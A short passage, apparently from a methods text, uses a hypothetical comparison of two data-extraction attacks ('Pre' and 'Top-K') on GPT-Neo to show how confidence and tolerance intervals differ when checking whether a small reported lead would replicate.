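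A small lead is much harder to check. Suppose that on GPT-Neo, Pre leads Top-K by an average of 60 addresses over ten runs, with standard deviations of 50 for Pre and 30 for Top-K. The 95% interval for the lead is 21 to 99, so it is statistically significant. But the tolerance for three new runs of each attack is −22 to 142, so an evaluator could find Top-K ahead by 20 addresses without contradicting the claim. She would need at least eight runs of each attack for the tolerance to exclude a tie.
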